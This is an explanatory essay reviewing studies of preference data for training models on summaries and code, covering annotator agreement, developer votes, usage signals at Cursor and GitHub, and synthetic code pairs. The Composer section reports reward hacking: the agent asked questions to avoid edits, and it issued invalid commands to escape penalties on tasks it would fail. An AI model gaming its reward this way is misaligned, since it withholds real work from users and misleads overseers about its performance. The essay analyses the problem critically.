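Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested many developers' view that disagreement is a fault in the data, using the comparisons from the 2020 project that had more than one annotator. In one pair, both summaries were sensible phrasings of a question about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places, and the annotators split 11 to 11. In another, all 22 chose the same summary.

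They made four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture of agreement levels, and a random selection. Then they trained a preference model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The mixed set produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set the least accurate. The low-agreement result is partly to be expected, because the label for an evenly split pair is close to random.

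The preference models also learned different things from the different sets. Gooding and Mansoor compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the scores and ratings rank the summaries in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
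| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Pairs on which everyone agrees seem to teach factual consistency well, perhaps because most people recognise a false statement as a fault. The mixed set did better on relevance, which measures whether a summary selects the important content. If this pattern is real, a developer who discards contested pairs to get cleaner data also loses some information about what readers find important. However, some of these differences may be due to chance, because the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed one, yet scored almost twice as high on factual consistency.

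### Errors that fluent text hides

Model-written summaries from 2019 often contained obvious mistakes. Newer models write more smoothly, which makes their mistakes harder to find. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to the source. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models score each sentence, then compared the human verdict with the lowest score and with the average. The average matched the human verdict better than the lowest score did for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

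Depending on the collection, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. An annotator rechecked samples of these sentences against the source and found that between 50% and 89% were unsupported claims that the original annotators had accepted, though some samples had as few as ten sentences.

These verdicts were on single summaries, so we can only infer that people compare summaries in the same way. If they do, padding can hide an error. A summary with one false sentence out of three has an average of 0.67, and adding three true but unnecessary sentences raises it to 0.83. Stiennon and colleagues partly guarded against this in their separate accuracy ratings, where any invented detail limited the rating to 5 out of 7, but their pairwise comparisons had no such limit.

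Annotators may not read a sentence that contains an error. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them. They tended to skip the later part of a response, especially the one they rejected. This is efficient, and the researchers did not find that it led to more disagreement. But two annotators who both stop early can agree while missing the same error.

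Rating qualities separately can reveal some of the differences that are lost when people make a single choice between summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five kinds of material. Annotators rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but rated GPT and Claude higher for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The five models also rated the summaries, and each model's ratings of its own summaries were excluded. The models also favoured the human summaries on content, but their ratings of human and model summaries were much closer for coherence and conciseness.

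Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overrated AI summaries because annotators gave only one overall preference, in which smooth writing could make up for missing information. That is plausible, but their own annotators also ranked the summaries overall, and they preferred the human summary to each model's between 66% and 90% of the time. Perhaps rating each quality first made them pay more attention to content. The quality of the human writing also matters. Reddit posters wrote the human summaries that lost in 2020, and a model that beats those would not necessarily beat a professional's. Developers have since released stronger models than the five Liu and colleagues tested.

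Ordinary annotators find errors even harder to spot in specialist subjects. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined AI summaries of clinical trials written for different audiences, including patients. One person rated 51 outputs on a scale from 1 to 3. The summaries averaged only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, and numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts compared a human-written summary with three from older models. The human version scored only slightly higher on a rubric covering qualities such as correctness and completeness, yet it was the first choice in 52% of responses.

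### Readers with different needs

A family doctor and a vaccine researcher may want different summaries of the same paper. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) therefore had people judge summaries that answered their own questions. Twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, described their work and asked a question they needed answered. Two models each wrote two summaries of relevant research, one using the volunteer's description and one without it. The volunteer then chose among the four summaries in a knockout tournament.

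In the final round, volunteers preferred the summary tailored to them 63% of the time. With the stronger model, tailoring multiplied a summary's odds of winning by 1.86, but the uncertainty range was 1.01 to 3.42, so the effect could be very small. The weaker model's tailored summaries did much worse.

Cachola and colleagues did not try to make their volunteers agree, because they expected people with different backgrounds to prefer different summaries. They argued that high agreement would have suggested a failure to capture what each reader needed. In the 2020 project, an annotator who consistently judged summaries from a nurse's perspective might have failed the trial for disagreeing with the researchers. Both approaches are reasonable, but the 2020 data measure how well a summary meets a shared standard, while the 2026 data measure whether it helped the person who asked.

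Existing automatic scores predicted these personal choices poorly. ROUGE and similar measures agreed with the volunteers only slightly more often than chance, and two AI judges did no better than chance on average. Scores that took the volunteer's description into account did not help either. Both judges were fairly old models, one with only 7 billion parameters, so current models might do better.

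Whether readers prefer a text can depend on what they know about it, and a preference pair would not record that knowledge. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a person had written and an AI had edited, while purely human and purely AI-written abstracts got 27% to 28% each. The preference came mainly from participants who knew how the abstracts had been written, 55% of whom chose the edited version.

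## Developers' judgements of code: votes, ratings and usage data

A reader can check a short summary against a Reddit post in a minute or two. Code takes longer to judge because the reader has to work out what each line will do when the program runs. But developers can judge things that tests don't, such as whether they would want to use the code. Some researchers recruit developers to compare programs, others collect votes through free tools, and companies record which suggestions their customers keep.

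### What developers can and cannot tell

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested 18 developers on pairs of Python programs where the better program could be determined automatically. In some pairs, only one program passed a thorough set of tests, and in others, one program needed fewer processor instructions. In the security pairs, one program had a vulnerability found by a scanning tool, and the other was GPT-4o's repaired version. Three developers judged each pair, and their majority view was scored, with a tie earning half a point.

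| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a clear choice | 19% | 11% | 74% |
| Score, with half a point for ties | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Correct when they did choose | 93% | 78% | 87% |

The last row follows from the other two. For security, ties on 74% of the pairs contributed 37 points, so the remaining 22.7 points came from the 26% of pairs where the developers chose one option over the other.

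The developers scored near chance on security mainly because they usually saw no difference between the programs. When they did see one, they were usually right. On efficiency, they nearly always chose one program, and more than a fifth of their choices were wrong. If the designers of a preference model discard ties, the model will learn little about security from these judgements, but the wrong efficiency choices will remain in the data and sometimes train it to favour the slower program.

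The developers' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. None of them reported low confidence in any category, and they reported "very high" confidence more often for security than for efficiency, though they scored lower on security. Their notes partly explain why they scored best on correctness. They could test the programs by hand, while judging speed and security takes specialist knowledge. Security experts would presumably have done better than these generalists. The answer key also came from a scanner, so a developer who had good reason to think a flagged line was harmless lost half a point.

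Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, or 23.4 minutes for all three developers combined. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per pair, using California's minimum wage. At that rate, the 65,000 comparisons behind the OpenAI team's final summary model would cost about $400,000, and experienced programmers earn far more than the minimum wage.

Liu and colleagues also asked the developers which of two programs they would rather use, with no answer key. They drew the pairs from 309 programming tasks but kept only the 145 on which the three developers' preferences did not conflict. They noted that even in the remaining pairs, each program sometimes had its own strengths, so the recorded choice was one of several reasonable ones.

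### Voting after running the code

People often misjudge whether a program works unless they run it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore built *BigCodeArena*, a public website that runs the code for them. A user types a request, two anonymous language models answer, and the site shows both programs running. The user can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code, then vote for either program, a tie or "both bad". The site waits until both programs are ready before showing either, so that a faster model has no advantage. In one example, a user asks for a photo gallery that adapts to the screen size. The code looks sensible in both answers, but only one produces an attractive, working gallery.

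Over five months the site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run. These votes therefore can't show how often running the code changed a voter's mind.

Users could also choose to compare the two programs on criteria such as correctness, efficiency and ease of maintenance, but the main ranking of models used only the overall vote. It counted both a tie and "both bad" as half a win for each model, so it did not distinguish two equally good programs from two bad ones.

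The votes were also used to test AI judges, which are language models prompted to say which output is better. Fifteen judges chose between the first program, the second and a tie, once with only the conversation and code and once with the results of running the code as well, such as error messages and screenshots. Thirteen agreed with the users more often when they had the results. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% agreement to 66.2%. On requests for diagrams it rose from 56% to 77%, probably because people judge a diagram by looking at it. Two models from the InternVL3 family got worse, and the larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Zhuo and colleagues attribute such drops to instability in handling images alongside text.

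An agreement rate of 66% is better than it sounds, because there were three options and another person might have voted differently from the user. The judges also saw only an initial screenshot, while users could click on things, and newer judges would probably do better. The improvement matters more than the rate itself, because a preference model that reads only the code lacks some of the evidence people used to vote, and more votes of the same kind won't supply it.

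The votes also depended on what voters could see. Many of the site's users wanted websites, games, diagrams or visual art. A few minutes of clicking is a good way to judge these, but it shows little about how the program would behave with a thousand users or how hard it would be to change. A website that stores passwords unprotected can win because its login page looks nicer. Most of the voters were unpaid visitors who had heard of the site through open-source communities, though the team also recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise.

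### When both programs are acceptable

Tests and scanners cannot settle every choice between two programs. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both are meant to be acceptable. The two programs in a pair differ on one of four axes:

- commenting: the share of lines that are comments;
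- modularity: the number of functions and modules per line of code;
- complexity: how quickly running time and memory use grow as the input gets larger;
- readability: a score built from surface features such as line length and the number of loops.

The researchers hired 73 experts with computer science degrees. Three of them rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, while uniformly random ratings would differ by 1.94. The experts agreed most on readability, with an average difference of 1.49, compared with 1.93 on commenting.

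Consistent but opposite tastes would scatter the ratings as widely as random answers, so the spread doesn't show that the experts answered at random. Haste may explain some of the disagreement. In a pilot, people rated about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, compared with nearly eight minutes in Liu and colleagues' study. Having the same experts rate some pairs twice would help separate stable tastes from hurried guesses.

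One pair contains the same function for generating Fibonacci numbers, first with a single comment and then with a comment on nearly every step, such as "Base case: if n is 1, return 0". One expert rated the pair 5 and two rated it 1. A small language model had written the extra comments, so the two who preferred the sparse version may dislike comments in general or only those that repeat the code. (The function also crashes when n is 0, but the experts were rating the comments.)

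Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 other software engineers, who said that choices on all four axes depend on the project and its requirements. But the experts who rated the pairs saw only a short description of the problem, with no project attached, and had to answer from their own working experience. An expert who pictures a list of ten customers may prefer the simpler program, while one who pictures ten million may prefer the program that can handle that many. This hidden context shapes the choice but is missing from the data. A preference model fitted to these ratings would therefore attribute the choice to the code alone, even though it depended partly on the job each expert had in mind.

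Five language models also rated the pairs. The best model's overall disagreement figure was 1.25, compared with 1.74 for the experts, but this does not show that it agrees with experts better than they agree with each other, because the two figures are calculated differently. The experts' figure is the average gap between two people's ratings, while a model's figure is the gap between its rating and the experts' average. The average is easier to match because it lies between the ratings it combines. For the Fibonacci pair, the experts' ratings of 5, 1 and 1 differ from one another by 4, 4 and 0, which gives a disagreement of 2.67. A model that rates the pair 3 is only 0.67 from the experts' average of 2.33. Under the formula used for models, the experts themselves would score 1.78 on this pair.

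The paper calls the model that answered 3 "GPT-5", but it is gpt-5-mini, a smaller model. Across the whole dataset, it spread its ratings over the scale in much the same proportions as the experts, so it gave strong ratings about as often as they did. But it didn't match them on which programs got those ratings. On individual pairs it was 1.85 points from the experts' average, further than all but one of the other models.

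In a separate test, 13 models chose between two code styles, once from a description and once from the code itself. For gpt-5-mini, the two choices matched only 25% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the style it said it preferred was usually not the one it chose when shown the code.

### Votes from inside the editor

A developer doing real work knows what the code is for and has a stronger reason to choose well. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from such developers through a free extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and each acceptance counts as a vote. A user who wants neither keeps typing.

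In three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, so well under 1% of the suggestions were voted on. A user who ignored both suggestions in a pair may have disliked them or may have already known what to type next.

Users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. The extension placed the models in random order, so this habit does not favour any model in the overall ranking. But it matters a great deal for a preference model, which learns from individual choices. The 86% figure would result if 72% of votes went to the top suggestion whatever it contained, and the other 28% depended on the code and were split evenly between the two positions. On that assumption, only 28% of the votes carry any information about the code.

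Chi and colleagues doubt that users were pressing Tab by reflex, because the median time to choose was six seconds for the top suggestion and nine for the bottom one. But six seconds is long enough to read the top suggestion, find it good enough and never look at the other. Speed also influenced the votes, as users were less likely to accept either suggestion the longer they had to wait.

The ranking of ten models by developers' votes in Copilot Arena had almost no relation to their rankings on three standard coding benchmarks, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. Its correlation with a ranking based on votes about coding answers in a chat window was higher, at 0.62. Ten models are too few for precise figures, but the paper gives a plausible explanation for the mismatch with benchmarks. Benchmarks consist largely of self-contained puzzles, which made up only 18% of the code in Copilot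 Arena. Of 90 win rates between models, 28 differed markedly between puzzles and code for websites and servers, while only six differed markedly between Python and other programming languages. A preference model trained on developers' opinions about puzzles may therefore be a poor guide to what they want in a web application.

### Does accepted code help?

Developers can accept code that doesn't help them. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks. Some worked without AI, some had automatic suggestions and some had a chat window. Those without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with CodeLlama-34b, a mid-sized model, were 64 seconds faster, while those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b were 10 seconds slower. Yet programmers accepted 5% of the larger model's automatic suggestions and 9%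 of the smaller model's.

The reversal may be due to chance, because neither the difference in acceptance nor the 64 seconds is statistically reliable. There is better evidence that acceptance depends on more than how useful the code is. Programmers were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it. More than half of those who commented on the larger model's automatic suggestions complained that it lacked context, and some mentioned code that was irrelevant or in the wrong programming language. People also accept suggestions just to see them properly formatted, then delete them.

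Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code remained unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from the larger CodeLlama model survived more often than those from the smaller one. This result fits the task times better than the acceptance rates do, but it covers only the first minute, so it doesn't show whether the code lasted. The models are very old, but the reasons people gave for accepting or rejecting suggestions would apply to newer ones too.

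### Training on accepted suggestions

Companies that sell coding tools can observe such choices on a far larger scale. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the user's next change, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the feature on what users accept. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

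0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold is a value judgement about the user's attention, because it treats one accepted suggestion as worth three unwanted interruptions. A user who hates interruptions might prefer a threshold of 50%, with rewards of 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the suggestion's size.

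The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want. Most users would probably call this an improvement, although the reward doesn't measure whether the accepted code was correct.

GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, followed a similar course with a feature that suggests edits to existing code. The first three columns of figures below show the changes GitHub reported for each 2025 release against the version it replaced. The last column is the shown rate multiplied by the acceptance rate.

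| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The acceptance rate rose every time, but the number of accepted suggestions rose only in April. Some developers had complained that the feature interrupted them, while others wanted it to be more assertive. GitHub acknowledges that there is "no universal preference". It chose a quieter default, added settings, and is exploring a version that adapts to each developer.

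GitHub had first trained this feature on pull requests, which are finished changes that developers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code. Pull requests omit the intermediate steps and contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions, and later added an AI judge that grades suggestions against criteria written by GitHub staff. These criteria shape the model, and users' behaviour helps decide which version GitHub releases. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May model before the November one succeeded.

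A high acceptance rate can also be a poor target. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also reports how many characters users accept and keep, a figure that rose by 20% with a new model. Counting characters has the opposite weakness, because a long-winded suggestion that the user keeps counts for more than a short one that does the same job.

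### Training on edits that last

Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks and change many lines at once, need a different signal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on users' reactions. The company can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, the improved agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

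The agent also learned to raise its score without doing better work. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions instead. Some questions are welcome, but the reward gave the agent no reason to stop asking, and it edited less and less until the team changed the formula. Earlier, the team had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty.

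Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done will notice them. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. The argument is fair for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, and many serious faults take longer to appear. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study saw no difference in most of the security pairs, even when asked about security. A user who hasn't noticed a security hole will keep the edit and not complain, so the agent gets the same reward as for safe code.

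### People outside the data

Since April 2026, GitHub has used Copilot interactions from individual accounts for AI training unless the user opts out, but it excludes accounts provided by businesses and other organisations (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub had already tried data from Microsoft employees and seen acceptance rates rise. There are good reasons to protect business customers' data, but excluding it will probably give students, hobbyists and freelancers more weight in training than professionals whose code has to pass review and last for years.

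Nearly all these signals leave out the judgement of whoever has to maintain the code later. Companies could capture some of that judgement by tracking whether code survives for months instead of minutes. This measure would still be ambiguous, because developers leave confusing code alone when they are afraid of breaking it, and delete good code when a product changes. Reviews by a project's maintainers, like those that METR collected, are more direct evidence.

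End users are even further removed from these judgements. For example, a developer at a clinic might accept a suggested booking form, try it with a mouse and move on. A blind patient whose screen reader can't detect the date field may complain months later, but nobody will connect the complaint with the accepted suggestion. BigCodeArena comes closest to including end users, because its voters use the programs and don't just read them. However, they mostly try programs they requested themselves, and few of them will have the patient's needs.

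Software also affects people who never use it. A letting agent might ask for a script that ranks applicants for a flat, and a model might write one that marks down anyone with a gap in their employment. If the developer keeps the code and the agent is satisfied, all the recorded feedback is positive, because an applicant marked down for a year of illness has no way to give any. Collecting more reactions from developers would still leave out the applicants. The model's designers would have to consult people affected by the code directly or write their interests into the criteria, as GitHub's staff do with the qualities they want in an edit.

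## Preference pairs made without asking anyone: commits, planted faults and AI judges

Liu and colleagues calculated that developers' judgements cost $6.10 per pair, so 350,000 pairs would cost about $2.1 million. Researchers who want a set that large have to determine which version in each pair is better without asking people to judge. They can use changes that programmers have already made, damage good code so that they know which version is worse, or ask an AI judge.

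### From a merged change to a preference pair

If somebody rewrites a function and the project accepts the change, the people involved presumably like the new version better. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, use this idea to build the largest public set of code preferences so far. It has more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages and covers five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability together with ease of maintenance. To make a pair from a commit, which is a recorded change to a project's code, the researchers:

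1. search GitHub's public archive for commits that alter a single file in an openly licensed project, leaving out those with messages such as "work in progress" or "addressed comments";
2. sort the commits by criterion, using small classifiers trained on commits that match search terms such as "speedup" or "memory leak", which AI models proposed;
3. keep commits that belong to a merged pull request and that nobody later reversed, from projects with at least 15 stars (users' bookmarks), five contributors and ten issues (reported problems or requests);
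4. show several AI models both versions and the commit message, have them rate the change from 1 to 5, and keep it if they agree that it clearly serves one criterion;
5. have a model write a request that either version could answer, and mark the later version as preferred.

Paul and colleagues treat the merge as implicit human approval. This is the best argument for the method, because the programmers were maintaining a real project and someone accepted the result. But a merge applies to a whole pull request, which may contain several commits, and the maintainer may not care about each one.

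The thresholds in the third step determine whose preferences the data includes. Paul and colleagues consider these thresholds a reasonable sign of good engineering practice, but they exclude scientists whose analysis scripts nobody else will maintain. The search also doesn't cover the private code of banks and hospitals. The pipeline drops changes described only as "addressed comments" because the message doesn't indicate the criterion, even though a reviewer may have specifically asked for the change.

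The search terms also shape what each criterion means. Those for readability include "dead code", "long method", "visitor pattern" and "refused bequest", a textbook name for a class that ignores most of what it inherits. Much of the list comes from the literature on object-oriented design. The classifiers were trained on commits that use these terms, though they can also find commits that use none of them.

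The AI models' ratings also remove information about trade-offs. A change gets one of the top two ratings only if it introduces no new problems and most of it serves the criterion in question. This makes the label cleaner, but a change that makes code faster but harder to read is less likely to get a high rating, and such changes would show how much readability a project will give up for speed.

All the commits used for training date from before March 2019, so people wrote both versions without today's AI tools. But the pairs also reflect the habits of that time, when Python's developers still supported Python 2.

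### A request written after the answer

Commits don't come with requests, so a model has to invent them. The prompt tells the model to act as a writer of programming contest problems and imitate one of five styles: a university assignment, a Quora question, a Stack Overflow question, a Google search or a contest problem. The request should leave an experienced developer equally likely to write the old or the new version of the code. This rule is sensible because a request for "a fast version" would reveal which version is preferred, but it also keeps the reason for the change out of the request.

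Suppose a shop's nightly sales report is so slow that it isn't ready when staff arrive. A programmer speeds it up by storing the results of a repeated calculation, which makes the code longer. The model might then write the question "How do I total orders by month in Python?", and the pair records the longer program as the better answer. The pair leaves out the programmer's intent, which was to have the report ready by morning. A student who asks the same question about twenty orders would be better off with the shorter program.

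Themis reduces this problem by usually naming the criterion during training, so this pair would mostly teach the preference model to recognize which program is faster. Someone still has to decide whether speed matters to the student.

Only about a third of the code pairs come from commits. The table shows the largest sources.

| Source | Pairs | Why one version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Merged GitHub changes | 126,586 | It came later, and AI models agree that it is better |
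| Code search data | 77,153 | It matches the query, while the other is a near miss |
| Planted bugs | 54,969 | A model added a bug to the other version |
| Contest programs | 46,431 | It is faster or uses less memory, usually by a factor of at least five |
| Generated security fixes | 37,690 | The other version has a vulnerability |

Most of the rest are correct and faulty contest programs. None of these sources consists of human votes, but before training on the code pairs, Paul and colleagues trained their models on about 110,000 general pairs, including 7,068 human votes from a public site for comparing chatbots.

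### What existing preference models miss

The same pipeline supplied part of a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, using later commits from other projects, and the rest came from existing datasets. Paul and colleagues tested dozens of preference models on this benchmark. For five of them, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the better program higher.

| Preference model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
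|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (general) | 88 | 67 | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| Nemotron-70B-Reward (general) | 89 | 61 | 66 | 66 | 73 |
| AceCodeRM-32B (code) | 74 | 58 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B (written grades) | 57 | 42 | 32 | 25 | 30 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94 | 85 | 95 | 88 | 95 |

The strong general models do well on correctness, but on speed they often score only 5 to 17 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on the other criteria helps a great deal. An 8-billion-parameter version of Themis scored 59% on speed when trained only on correctness pairs and 84% when trained on all the criteria.

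R3-Qwen3-14B writes its grade as text. Paul and colleagues attribute the poor results of such models to coarse grades, since a model that gives both programs a 4 has not picked the better one. Coarse grades can't explain the poor result of AceCodeRM, which learned from test results and produces finely graded scores. It got only 117 of the 289 memory pairs (40%) right. A lack of relevant training would leave it near 50%, so it seems to have learned something that favours the less efficient version.

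Themis leads partly because it was tested on pairs from its own pipeline. The largest Themis model scored 90% on readability pairs from that pipeline, but 59% on 128 pairs from an outside dataset, where a code analysis tool had confirmed the improvements in maintainability. Athene-RM-70B scored 54% on the outside pairs, and the best result, 67%, came from a general model with only 1.8 billion parameters. The outside set is too small to rank the models, but a fall from 90% to 59% is far too large to be chance. Either the analysis tool and the Themis pipeline use different criteria for maintainable code, or Themis learned features peculiar to its own pairs. Either way, its 88% for readability reflects agreement with particular labels more than agreement with readers.

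Themis's advantage over Athene holds up better on other tests. Themis scored 96% and Athene 81% on the security pairs that Liu and colleagues built for their own study, and 86% and 75% on an outside set of faster and slower programs.

### Planting the fault

To plant bugs, Themis starts from a programming problem with a solution that counts as correct. A model then rewrites the solution to contain logic errors while keeping the code's outward structure as similar as possible. The model may not use variable names or comments that hint at the bug, and it has to explain what it changed.

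Since the two programs look alike, a preference model can't separate them by length or tidiness and has to learn something about what the code does. The value judgement is also about as uncontroversial as any in this field, because hardly anyone wants broken code. The weakness is that a model generated the bugs. Programmers' own mistakes often come from misunderstanding what somebody wanted, and there is little room for that when a request is paired with a known solution.

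Other researchers have extended this approach to qualities on which people disagree. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, started with programming contest problems and collected 120,833 solutions that passed all the tests, some written by people and some by models. They then used automatic measures to choose winners:

- for "code smells" (signs of poor design), a program without a given Pylint warning beats one with it;
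- for efficiency, the program that needs the fewest processor instructions beats the one that needs the most;
- for complexity, the program with the fewest independent paths through it wins;
- for conciseness, the shortest program beats the longest.

Contest programs rarely have security holes, so Yin and colleagues planted some.

These pairs rely on the assertion that people favour concise code because it is easier to read and maintain. Despite the title, nobody compared two programs to make them. The shortest solution to a contest problem can be a dense line of single-letter names, which few people would want to maintain. Nguyen and colleagues did the opposite for summaries, building pairs in which the longer text always won.

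Yin and colleagues also treat freedom from code smells, like correctness, as a quality with an "objectively verifiable" best answer. Pylint's results are easy to verify, but they reflect its developers' conventions. After Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the models, was trained to imitate the preferred programs, the share of its working solutions without smells rose from 82% to 95%. This shows that the model learned the conventions, but not whether readers noticed a difference.

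### Having a model improve the code

Liu and colleagues also trained preference models on two kinds of machine-made pairs. They call the method CodeFavor.

The first kind of pair starts from 22,469 Python commits. An AI judge, Llama-3-70B, explains each change and then decides whether it clearly improves the code. If so, it writes a request and a criterion, and rewrites both versions to emphasize the difference. The programmer's own code therefore never reaches the preference model. The judge accepted 92% of the commits, which suggests either that most were real improvements or that the judge gave too much weight to the commit messages.

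One of the judge's rejections shows how a judgement can go wrong without context. A programmer had changed a tool so that it would still start if an optional package was missing. The judge explained the change correctly but called it minor and rejected the commit, even though the tool would not start without the change for users who lacked that package.

For the second kind of pair, a small model with 8 billion parameters attempted 50,661 programming exercises, and Llama-3-70B reviewed its answers. The larger model found 18% good enough and revised the rest, which gave 41,595 pairs with the revision preferred. In one example, the small model counts the words in a text with a loop, and the reviewer replaces the loop with a ready-made Python tool because that is shorter and more efficient. An experienced programmer would probably prefer the tool, but a beginner might learn more from the loop.

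The researchers also told the reviewer to ignore "trivial pitfalls", such as missing input validation. That is fair for a word-counting exercise, but attackers often break into public websites that don't check what users type in. The researchers presumably wanted to stop the reviewer from nagging, but they also decided that input validation, which matters in some programs, would rarely count in a program's favor in these pairs.

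Liu and colleagues removed comments from the reviewed code because a confident comment can make faulty code seem correct. When they trained and tested with comments included, overall accuracy fell by 6% to 7%. Removing comments keeps them from distorting judgements of correctness, but a preference model trained on such pairs learns nothing about which comments people find useful.

The results were good where a tool or a test could supply the answer. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, improved from 68.0% to 77.7% on average across correctness, efficiency and security. The much larger model that had made the training pairs scored 76.1%. On security alone, Mistral Nemo scored 97%, far above the developers' majority votes, but on correctness it scored only 59%, far below them.

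Liu and colleagues also tested it on the 145 pairs for which developers had said which program they would use. Mistral Nemo's accuracy on these pairs rose from 66.2% to 66.9%, a difference of one pair. Of three other models trained in the same way, one did not improve and two gained about 10 points, but none scored above 69%. The ambiguity of the developers' own choices must have partly limited the scores. Even so, learning to spot what a tool can verify did not reliably make the models better at predicting which program developers wanted to use.

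### Grading by written instructions

An AI judge can also grade whole sets of answers. In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) divided 10,000 programming requests equally among five qualities: following instructions, explanation, efficiency, readability and style. This balanced the data, but the researchers, not the people asking, decided what mattered for each request.

Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each request. Each model was also told to follow one of ten principles that ChatGPT had written for the quality in question. GPT-3.5 then graded the four answers from 1 to 5 and gave a reason for each grade. The best and worst answers became a preference pair.

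The instructions for grading readability repeatedly mention comments and documentation. The lowest grade is for code that is hard to follow, with few or no helpful comments. The highest requires comprehensive comments that make the code accessible to all users. One request asked for a search algorithm with an explanation of each important stage. GPT-3.5 described one answer as clear but gave it 2 out of 5 because its comments were minimal, and also criticized them for not discussing why the algorithm is useful. Another answer got full marks, partly because its comments compared the algorithm with a different one.

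The grades are defensible because this user had asked for explanations, but the same instructions applied to all 2,000 readability requests. Two of the three experts who rated Mokhova and colleagues' Fibonacci pair preferred the sparsely commented version, whereas a judge following the CodeUltraFeedback instructions would probably have agreed with the third.

The choice of judge matters as well as the instructions. Weyssow and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B in several ways and had two judges score its answers out of 10 by comparing them with reference answers from GPT-4.

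| Training | Score from GPT-3.5 | Score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| Imitating answers written by GPT-4 | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| Pairs labelled by GPT-3.5 | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| Imitation, then pairs | 7.08 | 5.85 |

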